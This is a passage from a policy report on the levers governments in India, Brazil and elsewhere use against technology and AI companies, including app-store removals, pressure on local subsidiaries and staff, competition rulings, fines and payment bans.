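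The stores were the main point of control because Bitchat had no server to block and no subscriber records to seize. The removal probably worked better on iPhones than on Android phones, which can still install the app from a file, and most phones in India run Android. But even an incomplete removal can seriously weaken this kind of app. A message needs a chain of nearby phones that have Bitchat, so each person who doesn't install it makes it less useful to the others.

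### AI that runs on the phone

Some AI apps also work without a server. Google's AI Edge Gallery, for example, lets people download small models and run them on a phone with no internet connection. A telecom operator may be able to block the download, but it never sees what users ask the model, because their questions stay on the phone. A government that wants to stop such an app has its best chance before people install it, and most people install apps from an app store.

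Removal from an app store would hurt an AI app that runs on the phone less than it hurt Bitchat, because the AI app works just as well when nobody nearby has it. The developer also can't disable installed copies by changing a server. Google can remotely disable harmful apps on Android phones, and has done so with malware. A government could order it to do the same to an AI app, but this would mean disabling software on phones that people already own, and Google would probably resist it more than a removal from the store.

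Other models come with the phone's operating system, so there is no separate app to remove. The government then has to deal with Apple or Google as the system's maker, and its strongest threat may be a sales ban like the one on the iPhone 16. When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in 2024, it left the features off iPhones sold in mainland China, where companies need official approval to offer generative AI to the public. Apple could also leave features off iPhones sold in a middle power if it valued that market enough.

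All of this applies only to small models. Frontier models are far too large to run on a phone, so their apps depend on the developer's servers. Removing ChatGPT from app stores would therefore be more like removing Telegram than Bitchat, and most existing users would hardly notice unless the government also blocked access to its servers.

### Secrecy and appeals

The rules under Section 69A require confidentiality about blocking requests and the action taken on them. The public learned of the October order because Dorsey posted Apple's notice. The notice cited Section 69A and said that Bitchat contained "content that is illegal in India", but it didn't identify the content and referred the developer to the ministry for more information. Three days later, according to *India orders removal of Jack Dorsey's Bitchat app from stores* (Senjo M R, 2026), unnamed government sources objected instead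 that anyone could use Bluetooth to pass messages across several phones, which they said was a law-and-order concern. Dorsey couldn't have met this objection by deleting content, because it was about how the app works.

Section 69A gives developers some formal protection. India's Supreme Court upheld it in 2015 because it provided for reasoned orders, a hearing and review by a court, according to CyberPeace's *When Bluetooth Became a Battleground*. The July notices relied instead on Section 79(3)(b), under which a company can lose its legal immunity for what users post if it doesn't remove unlawful material after the government notifies it. Sinha points out that this section doesn't require a hearing for the developer or a review committee. In February 2026 the government also cut the time to comply from 36 hours to three, which is too short for a foreign developer to find an Indian lawyer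 or get a court hearing.

Developers can challenge a block in a High Court afterwards, but they have had little success. In May 2023, India blocked Briar and 13 other apps in Jammu and Kashmir under Section 69A, citing their use by terrorists. Briar challenged the order in the Delhi High Court, which dismissed the case in July 2024. According to The Tech Trace, the judge said that principles such as the right to a fair hearing can be set aside in national security matters. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X Corp's broader challenge to the government's use of Section 79(3)(b).

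The stores could also go to court, but they have little reason to spend money and risk goodwill defending someone else's app. An AI developer would probably have to bring the case itself, while its app stayed out of the store. This makes store removal convenient for a government that wants to act quickly. But as with an unannounced network block, the developer can't comply if it doesn't know what to change.

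### Brazil and the chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp's business API lets companies' software exchange messages with WhatsApp users. Shops and banks use it for customer service, and AI companies used it to offer general-purpose assistants. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way. In October 2025, Meta announced that, starting January 15, 2026, new terms would bar AI companies from using the API to offer such assistants. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about its products, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, would stay in the app.

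Luzia and Zapia, two companies with AI assistants on WhatsApp, complained to CADE in November. They argued that WhatsApp was so widely used in Brazil that the terms could close the market for AI assistants in messaging apps. On January 12, three days before the terms were due to take effect, CADE's investigative branch opened an inquiry and suspended the terms in Brazil until it could decide the case. Meta then told AI companies that they could keep serving people whose phone numbers began with Brazil's country code, 55. A VPN doesn't change a user's phone number, so a platform that sorts users by number can apply a national rule blocking or allowing a service more precisely than a website can.

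On January 22, a federal court paused CADE's suspension of Meta's update, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta’s update*. Meta had also appealed to CADE's tribunal, which makes the agency's final decisions. It argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems and that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp to compete. On March 4, the tribunal unanimously rejected the appeal. It found that excluding every outside assistant was disproportionate to Meta's concerns, and that CADE's measure only kept things as they had been, without seriously harming Meta. CADE has treated the measure as binding since then.

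Meta then told CADE that from March 11 it would charge AI chatbot providers $0.0625 for each message their chatbots sent through the API outside WhatsApp's preapproved templates, the same rate as for marketing messages. A provider whose assistant sent one user ten replies a day would owe Meta $18.75 a month for that user. This is close to the $20 a month that OpenAI charges in the United States for ChatGPT Plus, its standard paid subscription, and a provider could hardly afford it for an assistant it offered free.

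CADE's investigators treated the charge as a breach of the suspension, and in April the tribunal agreed. Meta argued that the suspension only stopped it from excluding chatbots, and that the price was reasonable and in line with other platforms' prices. Carlos Jacques, the commissioner in charge of the case, answered that the suspension required Meta to let chatbots operate as they had before, without the new charge. He also linked the case to "constructive refusal to deal", the idea that a company can exclude rivals by setting terms they can't afford. CADE announced that the tribunal had upheld a fine of R$250,000 a day until Meta fully complied.

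At five reais to the dollar, the fine is about $50,000 a day. Meta would collect the same amount from 800,000 chatbot messages, or ten replies a day to 80,000 people, so even a modest number of users could bring in more than the fine if the assistants stayed and paid. If the price drove them away, Meta AI would have fewer competitors on WhatsApp. CADE could not raise the fine because Brazilian law caps this kind of daily fine at R$250,000. The final decision in the case is a more serious threat, because a company that breaks Brazil's competition law can be fined up to 20 percent of its revenue in the affected line of business.

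The European Union can put much more pressure on Meta during an ongoing case than Brazil can. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival assistants, according to Correio do Brasil's *Meta deve abrir WhatsApp para chatbots de IA rivais, diz UE* (2026). EU competition law lets the Commission fine a company up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it disobeys such an order. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, the maximum would be around $27 million a day, more than 500 times Brazil's fine. Brazil acted five months earlier, but Meta had less to lose there by not fully complying.

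The April decision appears to be the latest public step in the Brazilian case. As of early December 2026, CADE doesn't seem to have made a final ruling on Meta's terms, and public evidence doesn't clearly show whether Meta has dropped the charge or paid the fine.

### Brazil's digital markets bill

CADE had to wait for Meta to announce its terms and then show that they were likely to harm competition. A bill that the lower house of Brazil's Congress passed on December 3, 2026 would let CADE set rules for the largest technology companies in advance. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, a new digital markets department within CADE would prepare cases for designating companies as "systemically relevant" and placing special obligations on them, and CADE's tribunal would make the final decisions. The bill now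 goes to the Senate.

The amendments that the deputies rejected show how much discretion CADE would have. One would have let it designate a company only after a final conviction for breaking competition law. Another would have limited the designation to the company under investigation. Covering the whole corporate group matters in a case like WhatsApp's, where the messaging service and the competing assistant belong to the same group. A third would have made the bill's list of obligations exhaustive. Without that amendment, CADE could write an obligation specifically about AI assistants on messaging platforms.

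The deputies also rejected an attempt to stop companies from charging for access when CADE makes them open their systems to others. Meta could therefore comply with an order to admit rival chatbots and still charge them, so CADE would have to argue about the price again.

An AI developer could eventually become a target as well. The government's original text applied to groups with annual revenue above R$5 billion in Brazil or R$50 billion worldwide, and OpenAI passed the worldwide threshold in 2025. CADE would also have to find that the company held a powerful position in a digital market.

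The Senate may not pass the bill. Folha de S.Paulo's *Governo Lula e relator querem aprovar regulação concorrencial das big techs* (2026) reported in October that the United States opposes it, and that the Congress taking office next year will be further to the right and could stall it. *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs* (Martins, 2026) notes that the bill is purely economic regulation and doesn't cover content moderation. CADE could use it to decide which chatbots Brazilians find on WhatsApp and on what terms, but a rule about what those chatbots may tell a child would need a different law.

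## How much power does a company's local subsidiary give a state?

A local subsidiary gives a court bank accounts it can freeze and staff it can summon. The subsidiary rarely employs anyone who can change an AI model, so the state has to rely on the parent company abroad complying to protect what it has in the country. Brazil has tried this twice against X. In 2024 a judge took millions of reais from X and Starlink within weeks. In 2026 three agencies ordered X to fix Grok, and by early December they didn't appear to have fined anyone.

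### What a court can reach

Bank accounts are the easiest target. A Brazilian judge can enter a company's tax number and an amount into Sisbajud, an electronic system that connects the courts to the banks, and the banks freeze whatever the company holds up to that amount. If the accounts hold too little, the judge can order an advertiser or business customer that owes the company money to pay the court instead. The judge can also seize property such as servers or office equipment, but a software company's sales office seldom contains much of value.

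Local staff can receive a court's orders, hand over documents and answer questions. A judge can also threaten them with fines or arrest for what the parent company does.

How much money a court can collect from a subsidiary depends on how the parent has arranged its business. Many technology companies pay a subsidiary's costs plus a small margin, while customers sign their contracts with a company abroad. Suppose such a subsidiary spends $1 million a month and keeps three months' costs in the bank. A court could then collect about $3 million of a $100 million fine, unless the parent chose to pay the rest. It could collect far more from a subsidiary that bills local customers itself, because the company's revenue from that country passes through the subsidiary's accounts every month.

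A state can require a company without a subsidiary to name a legal representative, but the representative is often a local law firm, which doesn't hold the company's revenue or employ its engineers.

### Brazil suspends X

The 2024 dispute began when Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to suspend some accounts of people he was investigating for links to the attack on government buildings in Brasília on January 8, 2023. X refused, calling the orders illegal censorship, and its fines grew. In August 2024 Moraes threatened to have X's legal representative in Brazil arrested. On August 17 X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office to protect its staff, but it kept the service available to Brazilians.

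The court now had nobody to send its orders to. On August 28, in a post on X, it gave Musk 24 hours to name a new legal representative. He let the deadline pass, and on August 30 Moraes ordered telecom operators to block X throughout Brazil until the company suspended the accounts, paid its fines and named a representative.

Moraes also ordered Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores, but he withdrew that part of the order the same day. He kept a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000 at the time) a day for any person or company that used a VPN to access X. A panel of five justices unanimously upheld the suspension on September 2. One of them, Luiz Fux, objected to fining people who had no part in the case, unless they used X for things like racist posts or obstructing investigations.

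The court could hardly have found everyone who read X through a VPN. But newspapers, politicians and brands post under their own names, so anyone could see if they kept using it. The fine was therefore probably best at deterring the users who mattered most to X's business.

Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, which belonged to Musk's company SpaceX and had no role in the dispute over user accounts on X. On September 13 the court announced that banks had transferred R$18.35 million to the Brazilian treasury to cover X's fines. About R$7.3 million (40 percent) came from X and R$11 million from Starlink. Moraes then unfroze the remaining money. X stayed blocked because it still hadn't suspended the disputed user accounts or named a representative.

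On September 18 many Brazilians found that X worked again. The company had updated its app and moved its traffic to Cloudflare, where operators couldn't block X's addresses without also blocking banks and other Brazilian websites. X said it had changed network providers for technical reasons and had restored access by accident. Cloudflare moved X's traffic to separate addresses, which operators could block, and Moraes set a new fine of R$5 million for each day X remained accessible.

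Two days later X suspended the accounts and reappointed its former representative. Moraes demanded another R$10 million for the two days of access and R$300,000 from the representative herself. X paid, and Moraes lifted X's suspension on October 8, after 39 days.

The seizure collected the money but doesn't seem to have changed X's behavior, since the app update came five days later. The block probably did more to change it. X's rival Bluesky gained more than two million users in the first week or so, most of them Brazilian, and when X returned, it said that giving Brazilians access had been its priority throughout. The new daily fine may have influenced the timing, because at that rate X would have owed more in two days than the court had found in X's accounts.

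### When one company pays another's fine

Moraes took Starlink's money on the theory that companies under common control can form one economic group, whose members are liable for each other's debts. Without such a rule, an owner could protect money from one company's creditors by keeping it in another company. X had just closed its Brazilian office, and without Starlink's money the court would have collected R$11 million less than it was owed.

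Brazilian law clearly supports a milder version, in which a foreign company's Brazilian branch or office shares liability for the company's fines, under Article 12 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's main internet law. But Starlink was not a branch of X. It belonged to SpaceX, which had outside investors who owned no part of X and gained nothing from X's defiance.

The Civil Code lets courts ignore the separation between companies when the owners have abused it, for example by mixing the companies' assets. Since 2019 it has also specified that belonging to the same group is not enough. Courts normally hear the affected company before ignoring the separation, but Starlink learned of the freeze only after it happened, and another justice rejected its challenge on procedural grounds. A court has good reason to freeze money without warning, because the owner could otherwise move it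 abroad in minutes. That risk ended once the banks had frozen the accounts, so the court could have heard Starlink before handing its money to the treasury.

Brazilian courts have nevertheless been unreceptive to companies that argue they are legally separate from others in their group. Mariana Valente, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, made this point to Dias (2026), in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*. Brazilian labor and consumer law also make it easier to collect one company's debts from others in its group, so judges were already familiar with looking past this separation.

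The objection about different owners is weaker today. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now owns the social network, Starlink and the developer of Grok. In 2024 Starlink had roughly 250,000 Brazilian customers, who each paid about R$180 a month. The monthly total, about R$45 million, is six times what the court found in X's accounts.

The theory is much less useful against a company that only makes AI. Google and Microsoft have large Brazilian businesses besides their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no sister company like Starlink whose accounts a judge could freeze. Freezing Starlink's accounts could also disrupt service to rural schools and remote towns that have few alternatives, and investors may hesitate to put money into a country where one company can be made to pay another's fines.

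### Brazil and Grok

X used the separate-companies argument again in January 2026, when Brazilian authorities asked it about Grok's sexual images. In a letter to the Justice Ministry, X's local subsidiary, X Brasil, said that the @Grok account was like any other user's account and that X Brasil's own role was limited. Treating @Grok as a user would have made its images user content, for which Brazilian law gave platforms more protection.

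On January 20 the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF), the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) and the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) sent X Brasil a joint recommendation. They told it to stop Grok from making sexual images of children, or of adults who hadn't consented, and to set up procedures within 30 days for removing existing images. They also asked for monthly reports and a study of the risks to personal data. X Brasil had until January 27 to confirm that it had acted on the first demand and agreed to the rest.

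MPF, Senacon and ANPD answered the argument about separate companies with Article 11 of the Marco Civil. Under that article, Brazilian law applies to a foreign company if it offers its service to Brazilians or if a member of its corporate group is established in Brazil. They found that X met both conditions. They also argued that X was a co-author of the images and not just an intermediary, because users made them with an AI tool that X had created and offered. They therefore doubted that X was covered by the legal protection platforms have for users' posts. In a technical note, ANPD (2026) added that X had deliberately built Grok into its platform and so was responsible for limiting the risks.

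The recommendation was less clear about which company it was addressing, calling X Brasil the controller of the platform in one place and X Corp's representative in another. On January 27, X Brasil replied that X Corp and xAI operated independently of it and that it "does not possess technical or legal means to intervene" in how the platform works. Yet its letter also described changes that engineers had made to Grok worldwide on January 20. X Brasil may well have been unable to make those changes itself, but it could evidently reach the people who did.

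The agencies objected that X had supplied no technical evidence for its claims and that their own preliminary tests still found failures. On February 11, ANPD and Senacon ordered X to stop the images immediately in every version of Grok and to prove within five business days that its measures worked. MPF demanded monthly figures on removed posts and suspended accounts. The agencies warned of fines and court action, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026).

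In April, ANPD expected to reach a preliminary decision by the end of June (Figueiredo, *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June*, 2026). Most of the evidence X had submitted was still its own statements. ANPD doesn't appear to have published a decision since, and none of the three agencies seems to have announced a fine over Grok by early December 2026. On November 27, Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police were checking platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

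The two disputes moved at different speeds partly because different institutions ran them. In 2024 one judge could give orders directly to banks and telecom operators. In 2026 the agencies had to gather evidence and give X time to answer before punishing it, and ANPD's decisions can be appealed. X also answered letters and promised improvements in 2026, which made a suspension harder to justify than in 2024, when it had closed its office and ignored a court.

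### A subsidiary that passes orders on

Brazil's electoral court required internet platforms to explain how they would follow its rules for the October 2026 elections, including rules on AI. In its *Plano de Conformidade*, filed in August 2026, X Brasil repeats that it is independent and has no technical or legal means to alter X or Grok. It says that Brazilian users' contract is with X Corp in the United States, and that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, trains and runs Grok.

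The filing then explains how a Brazilian order reaches the engineers. The order arrives at an email address reserved for the electoral courts. Local staff and two outside law firms check that it is genuine and work out what it covers and when it is due. They can contest it or ask the court to clarify it. Otherwise they send it to X's global teams, who remove the post or restrict the account and confirm this to the lawyers. The lawyers then report back to the court.

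X had also changed its recommendation system for Brazil, which from August 14 stopped showing users the official accounts of candidates they didn't follow. X Brasil points out that anyone can inspect the filter, Brazil2026ElectionFilter, in X's published code. X Brasil also said in the filing that SpaceXAI was adding safeguards to make Grok less likely to recommend a candidate, and that Grok would restrict images of candidates in Brazil during the period around the vote when the electoral rules ban them.

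Outsiders can check the published code for the recommendation filter, but not whether X runs exactly that code. The promises about Grok are harder to verify because they involve reducing risks but set no measurable target. Still, the filing weakens the argument that a Brazilian order can't affect Grok because X Brasil doesn't control it. An order can work if X Brasil can pass it on and the parent company has enough reason to obey.

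### Fines with and without local assets

On August 25, 2026, ANPD announced a fine of R$153.7 million (about $31 million) against another company that develops AI, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance trains its own large language models, but this case was about children's data on TikTok. ANPD (2026) found five violations, including that the company had no valid legal basis for processing the data of children who used TikTok without an account.

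Brazil's data protection law caps each fine at 2 percent of the group's annual revenue in Brazil or R$50 million, whichever is lower. ByteDance's five fines could therefore have totaled at most R$250 million. They averaged R$30.7 million, which implies that ByteDance earns at least R$1.5 billion a year in Brazil. A chatbot company with R$100 million in Brazilian revenue would face at most R$2 million per violation, however large it was elsewhere.

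ByteDance could appeal to ANPD's board, but it isn't publicly clear whether it did or whether it has paid. If it doesn't pay once the fine is final, federal attorneys can sue to collect it and add the company to two government registers of debtors, according to ANPD's *Despacho Decisório 27* (2026). Being on those registers could interfere with getting public contracts and credit in Brazil. ByteDance sells advertising and runs an online store there, so it has income from customers that the attorneys could pursue.

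ByteDance must also delete the data it collected unlawfully, and faces a daily fine if it doesn't. ANPD got the company to agree to stop showing ads in Brazil to people without an account and to give users under 16 the strictest privacy settings by default. But the fine came at least 19 months after ANPD's technical note on the violations, which dates from 2024. At the same pace, the Grok investigation would not produce a fine before August 2027.

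Clearview AI shows what happens when a regulator can find no local assets. The American company built a face recognition service from billions of photos copied from the internet, including many of Europeans. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total almost €96 million, and Clearview isn't known to have paid any of it. The company has no office or customers in the European Union and argues that EU law doesn't apply to it.

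The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. A director who faces a fine or arrest in Europe may have to stop traveling there, which puts some pressure on the company, but far less than local assets that the state could seize. Unlike Clearview, most AI developers want European customers. Fines are more likely to go uncollected in countries where a developer has users but little revenue.

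Iraq has been trying to get a foreign company, Telegram, to establish any legal presence in the country. On November 16, 2026, Iraq's communications regulator ordered a block on Telegram and gave the operator 30 days, until December 16, to put its legal status in order. EconoTimes' *Iraq Orders Telegram Access Block With 30-Day Compliance Deadline* (2026) reports that the regulator set no date for the block to begin and didn't promise to cancel it if Telegram complied. In May, when the regulator announced that the service could resume, Telegram's managers had already pledged to follow Iraqi law.

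Such a deadline can give a company another reason to wait. Telegram gains less by registering if it can't be sure that this will prevent the block, and a registered office would give Iraq something new to threaten. Brazil's 2024 demand was easier to act on because the court listed what X had to do and restored the service once X had done it.

### India's compliance officers

India puts responsibility on named people. Under its 2021 rules for online intermediaries, a social media service with more than five million registered users in the country must appoint a chief compliance officer. The officer must be a senior employee who lives in India and can be liable in court if the company fails to take the required care over users' posts. The service must also appoint a contact person whom the police can reach at any hour and a resident officer to handle users' complaints.

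A company that breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what its users post. Losing it costs nothing at first, but anyone harmed by a post can then sue the company over it, and the police can treat the company as a suspect. With millions of posts a day, the company can't estimate how much this will cost.

Twitter (now X) missed the May 2021 deadline to appoint these officers. In July the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its immunity. Twitter appointed permanent officers, and in August the government accepted that the company was complying. The threat worked within about three months, but appointing three people was a small concession.

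Uttar Pradesh police had meanwhile summoned Manish Maheshwari, the head of Twitter's Indian subsidiary, over a video users had posted. He argued that the subsidiary didn't control what appeared on Twitter. The Karnataka High Court canceled the summons in July 2021 because the police had shown nothing to connect him with the offense. This argument, which X Brasil also made, has had some success in India, where it protected an employee from the police, but Brazil's agencies rejected it when X used it to avoid the company's own duties.

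In January 2026 India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about Grok's sexual images, and warned that X could lose its immunity. X then blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Indian government sources. The threat worked because Grok's images appeared on a social network that needs the immunity.

India's leverage would probably be weaker against a standalone chatbot. The immunity covers information that other people supply, and a chatbot writes its own answers, so OpenAI may have little immunity to lose when ChatGPT defames someone. The duty to appoint a compliance officer applies to services that mainly let users interact with one another, which ChatGPT doesn't. India could extend the duty to chatbots, but it would need a penalty other than loss of immunity.

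### What AI developers have in Brazil, India and Indonesia

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have had subsidiaries in all three countries for years. These mostly sell advertising or cloud services and deal with governments. In India some also employ many engineers, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has researchers in Bengaluru. An Indian court could summon those researchers, but they couldn't change Gemini on their own, because Google decides in the United States what it releases.

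Companies whose main business is AI arrived later. OpenAI registered an Indian company in 2025, and its first job advertisements there were for sales staff. It also announced an office in São Paulo that year. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026 to work with Indian customers and partners. Such offices give a government someone to call and perhaps some local contracts, but the models and the people who train them stay elsewhere.

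Indonesia has less of this leverage. OpenAI runs its Southeast Asian business from Singapore, and neither it nor Anthropic appears to have announced an Indonesian office. X has no office there either, which the communications ministry has complained about. X still paid the ministry a fine of nearly 80 million rupiah, about $5,000, in October 2025 for failing to remove pornography. The ministry could threaten to block the service, and the fine was very small for X. A state can collect small fines this way without any assets to seize, but a company would weigh a large fine against what it would lose by leaving the country.

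Chinese developers' local presence is just as uneven. ByteDance has large businesses in Brazil and Indonesia, while DeepSeek doesn't appear to have a company in any of the three countries.

This exposure should grow as developers sign more contracts with local businesses, especially if the developers' local subsidiaries send the invoices. A developer can slow that growth by billing from Ireland or Singapore. Governments can speed it up by buying AI only from companies registered in the country.

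### Are local employees hostages?

Critics call rules that require local staff "hostage-taking laws" and argue that governments want people in the country whom they can threaten when the parent company refuses an order. Russia is their best example. In 2021 it passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices. That September, the authorities wanted Apple and Google to remove opposition leader Alexei Navalny's app, which recommended candidates to voters. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. After agents found her again at a hotel, both companies removed the app within hours.

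Brazil has threatened employees too. In March 2016 police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice president in São Paulo, because WhatsApp hadn't given a judge messages sought in a drug case. Facebook owned WhatsApp, but Dzodan didn't run it, and WhatsApp said it didn't have the messages. Another judge released him the next day. In 2024, according to X, Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes froze the personal bank accounts of its representative even after she resigned.

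In both Brazilian cases, the threat failed to get what the judge wanted. Dzodan couldn't hand over messages that WhatsApp didn't have. X closed its office, which left the court with fewer people to reach, and returned only after the court blocked the service. Other companies could reasonably decide to keep their staff elsewhere, such as in Singapore, so a government that jails one manager may lose the local offices it would need to enforce later orders.

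The charge is less convincing against the requirement itself. Most countries expect a foreign bank to have a local officer who is responsible for preventing money laundering, and few people call that officer a hostage. But the officer can stop a suspicious payment, while an AI company's local sales manager can't retrain a model or add a filter. Punishing the manager when the parent company refuses to act punishes them for a decision they didn't make. Personal penalties are easier to defend for tasks the employee controls, such as passing on an order on time or not destroying evidence.

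A state can write its rules to respect that difference. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that internet platforms operating in the country must have a company there as their representative, with full power to answer for them. Fines then fall on a company, although a judge could still threaten its managers. The European Union's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. The representative must resign and inform the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think the developer is breaking its duties. South Korea's AI law also requires large foreign companies to name a domestic representative.

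None of these rules guarantees that there will be money to collect. Regulators solve that problem for foreign insurers by making them keep assets in the country to pay customers if the parent won't. A government could ask a large AI developer for a similar deposit and collect fines from it without putting any employee at risk, though a developer with little revenue in the country might prefer to leave.

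## Can a state cut off an AI company's payments?

A state can order its banks and payment firms to refuse payments to an AI company, and an established company can't easily disguise itself to get around the order. But the order wouldn't stop the service itself, so free users would hardly notice. Some paying customers could keep paying through an app store, a foreign card or a contract signed abroad. The order hurts developers most when they sell directly to local businesses.

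### How the money reaches the developer

Suppose someone in India uses a card to buy ChatGPT Plus on OpenAI's website for 1,999 rupees a month. A payment processor, which handles card payments for online sellers, collects the card details. OpenAI chose the American company Stripe for this in 2023. The processor works with a bank that receives money for sellers. That bank sends a payment request to the bank that issued the card, through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The issuing bank approves or refuses within seconds. If it approves, OpenAI receives the money a few days later, minus fees.

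India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), licenses the issuing bank and authorizes the card network, but it may have no authority over the processor and the seller's bank if they are abroad. The issuing bank can stop a payment on its own if it can identify the seller as an AI company. Each payment request includes the seller's name, its country and a four-digit code for its type of business. Gambling has its own code, so a bank can refuse all gambling payments. AI services don't appear to have one, so a government would have to give banks a list of sellers and keep it up to date.

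OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing* shows that ChatGPT subscribers can also pay with UPI in India, Pix in Brazil and GoPay in Indonesia. UPI and Pix move money directly between bank accounts, and GoPay is a phone wallet. The RBI authorizes the organization that runs UPI, Brazil's central bank runs Pix itself, and Indonesia's central bank licenses GoPay. These methods make ChatGPT easier to buy for people without credit cards, but they also make it easier to cut off, because a local firm usually receives the money before sending it abroad. The state can therefore give orders to that firm as well as to the payer's bank or wallet provider. A court could also freeze the money while the local firm holds it, as Brazil's Supreme Court did with Starlink's accounts.

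If the user subscribes in the phone app instead, Apple or Google takes the payment, keeps a commission and passes on the rest. The user's bank sees only a payment to Apple or Google, which could be for a chatbot or a game. Central banks generally don't license the app stores' billing systems, so a government would have to order Apple or Google to stop selling the subscription.

### India's bans on card networks

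Payment rules can bind very large foreign companies. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) gave payment firms six months to start storing their Indian payment data only in India. The rule covered the full details of each transaction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three foreign card companies still hadn't satisfied the RBI two and a half years after the deadline.

On April 23, 2021, the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express and Diners Club from taking new customers in India from May 1 (India TV, *American Express*). On July 14 it announced the same restriction for Mastercard, starting on July 22 (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). Existing customers could keep using their cards.

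The RBI lifted its ban on Diners Club in November 2021. The ban on Mastercard lasted almost 11 months, until June 16, 2022, when the RBI cited the company's "satisfactory compliance" with the storage rule (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). The ban on American Express lasted nearly 16 months, until August 24, 2022, when the RBI gave the same reason (Reserve Bank of India, 2022).

The bans inconvenienced few people, so the RBI could keep them in place for a long time. They still hurt the card companies. RBL Bank, for example, had issued its credit cards only on Mastercard's network, and it signed an agreement with Visa the day the RBI announced the ban.

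A ban on new customers could hurt an AI company faster, because chatbot subscribers can cancel every month. If 8 percent cancel each month and the company can't replace them, 61 percent of the original subscribers remain after six months and 37 percent after a year.

The RBI has also changed how foreign companies sell subscriptions. From October 2021 it required banks to refuse automatic card payments unless they followed new rules on notifying customers and getting their approval. Many subscriptions failed, and by mid-2022 Apple had stopped taking Indian cards in its App Store. Under a limit set in 2022, customers must approve each automatic payment above 15,000 rupees. ChatGPT Pro cost 19,900 rupees a month when OpenAI introduced rupee prices in August 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Rolls Out India Pricing; UPI Payments Now Accepted*. OpenAI accepted UPI for every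 plan at first but now excludes Pro, possibly because of the 15,000-rupee limit.

However, the RBI was regulating payments in all these cases. Mastercard needs the RBI's authorization to operate in India, while OpenAI doesn't need it to run a chatbot. The RBI would struggle to justify a payment ban over what ChatGPT tells children, so the government would probably need a law that requires banks to refuse such payments.

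### Payment bans on gambling

India passed a law of this kind for gambling in August 2025. It bans online games played for money and makes it a crime for banks and payment firms to process payments for them, punishable by up to three years in prison. Dream11, the largest Indian fantasy sports company, stopped its paid contests within a day of Parliament passing the law. UPI payments to gaming companies fell by about a quarter from July to August. If they had stayed at July's level until Parliament passed the law on August 21, they must have fallen by almost 80 percent in the last ten days of the month.

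The law also made it a crime to offer the games, and Dream11 had its offices and managers in India, so the payment ban was only part of the pressure on the company. Offshore betting sites are harder to stop. They have long collected money from Indians through "mule accounts" rented or bought from ordinary people, so the bank sees a transfer to a person or a small shop instead of a betting site.

Brazil took a different approach and licensed betting companies. Since January 2025, only licensed companies may take bets nationally, and banks and payment firms may not process payments for the others. In the first half of 2025, payment firms closed a few hundred accounts connected with illegal betting. By then the government had also blocked more than 15,000 betting sites. The consulting firm LCA estimated in June 2025 that unlicensed sites still had 41 to 51 percent of the market. The licensed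 companies' trade association commissioned the study and had an interest in a high figure, since it argues that heavy taxes and restrictions drive people to illegal sites. But even a much lower figure would mean that a lot of money was reaching unlicensed sites.

A payment ban would probably work better against OpenAI or Anthropic than against an offshore betting site. These companies have auditors, investors and banks, so they could hardly collect subscriptions through strangers' accounts. But resellers might collect payments for them, as they did in Russia after Visa and Mastercard stopped handling foreign purchases on Russian cards in March 2022.

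In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia announced restrictions on access to Grok but not on payments for it. An order to block payments might have suited the problem, because X had by then limited Grok's image tools on the social network largely to paying subscribers. Banks could have refused new payments to X without blocking Grok for people who didn't pay. But people who had already paid for a year would have kept the tools for months, and bank records would have shown those who subscribed through the phone app as customers of Apple or Google.

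### Taxes on foreign AI services

Taxes give a government less leverage over AI companies, but companies accept them more readily. Indonesia appoints foreign companies to collect value-added tax (VAT) on what they sell to Indonesians. A company can qualify with annual sales of 600 million rupiah (about $34,000), even if it has no office in Indonesia. Once appointed, it adds 11 percent to its prices, sends the money to the government and reports its sales.

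In November 2025 Indonesia's tax authority appointed OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an American company in the OpenAI group, to collect value-added tax. Direktorat Jenderal Pajak's *Pajak Digital Capai RP44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE* (2025) reports that 254 companies had been appointed, of which 215 had collected and paid the tax. Customers bear most of the cost, so a company has little reason to refuse.

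The authority removed OpenAI from the list five months later. It called this an administrative adjustment and gave no reason, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*. It added the AI search company Perplexity in the same month. OpenAI may have started selling through a different company in its group, so the removal alone doesn't show that OpenAI refused to pay.

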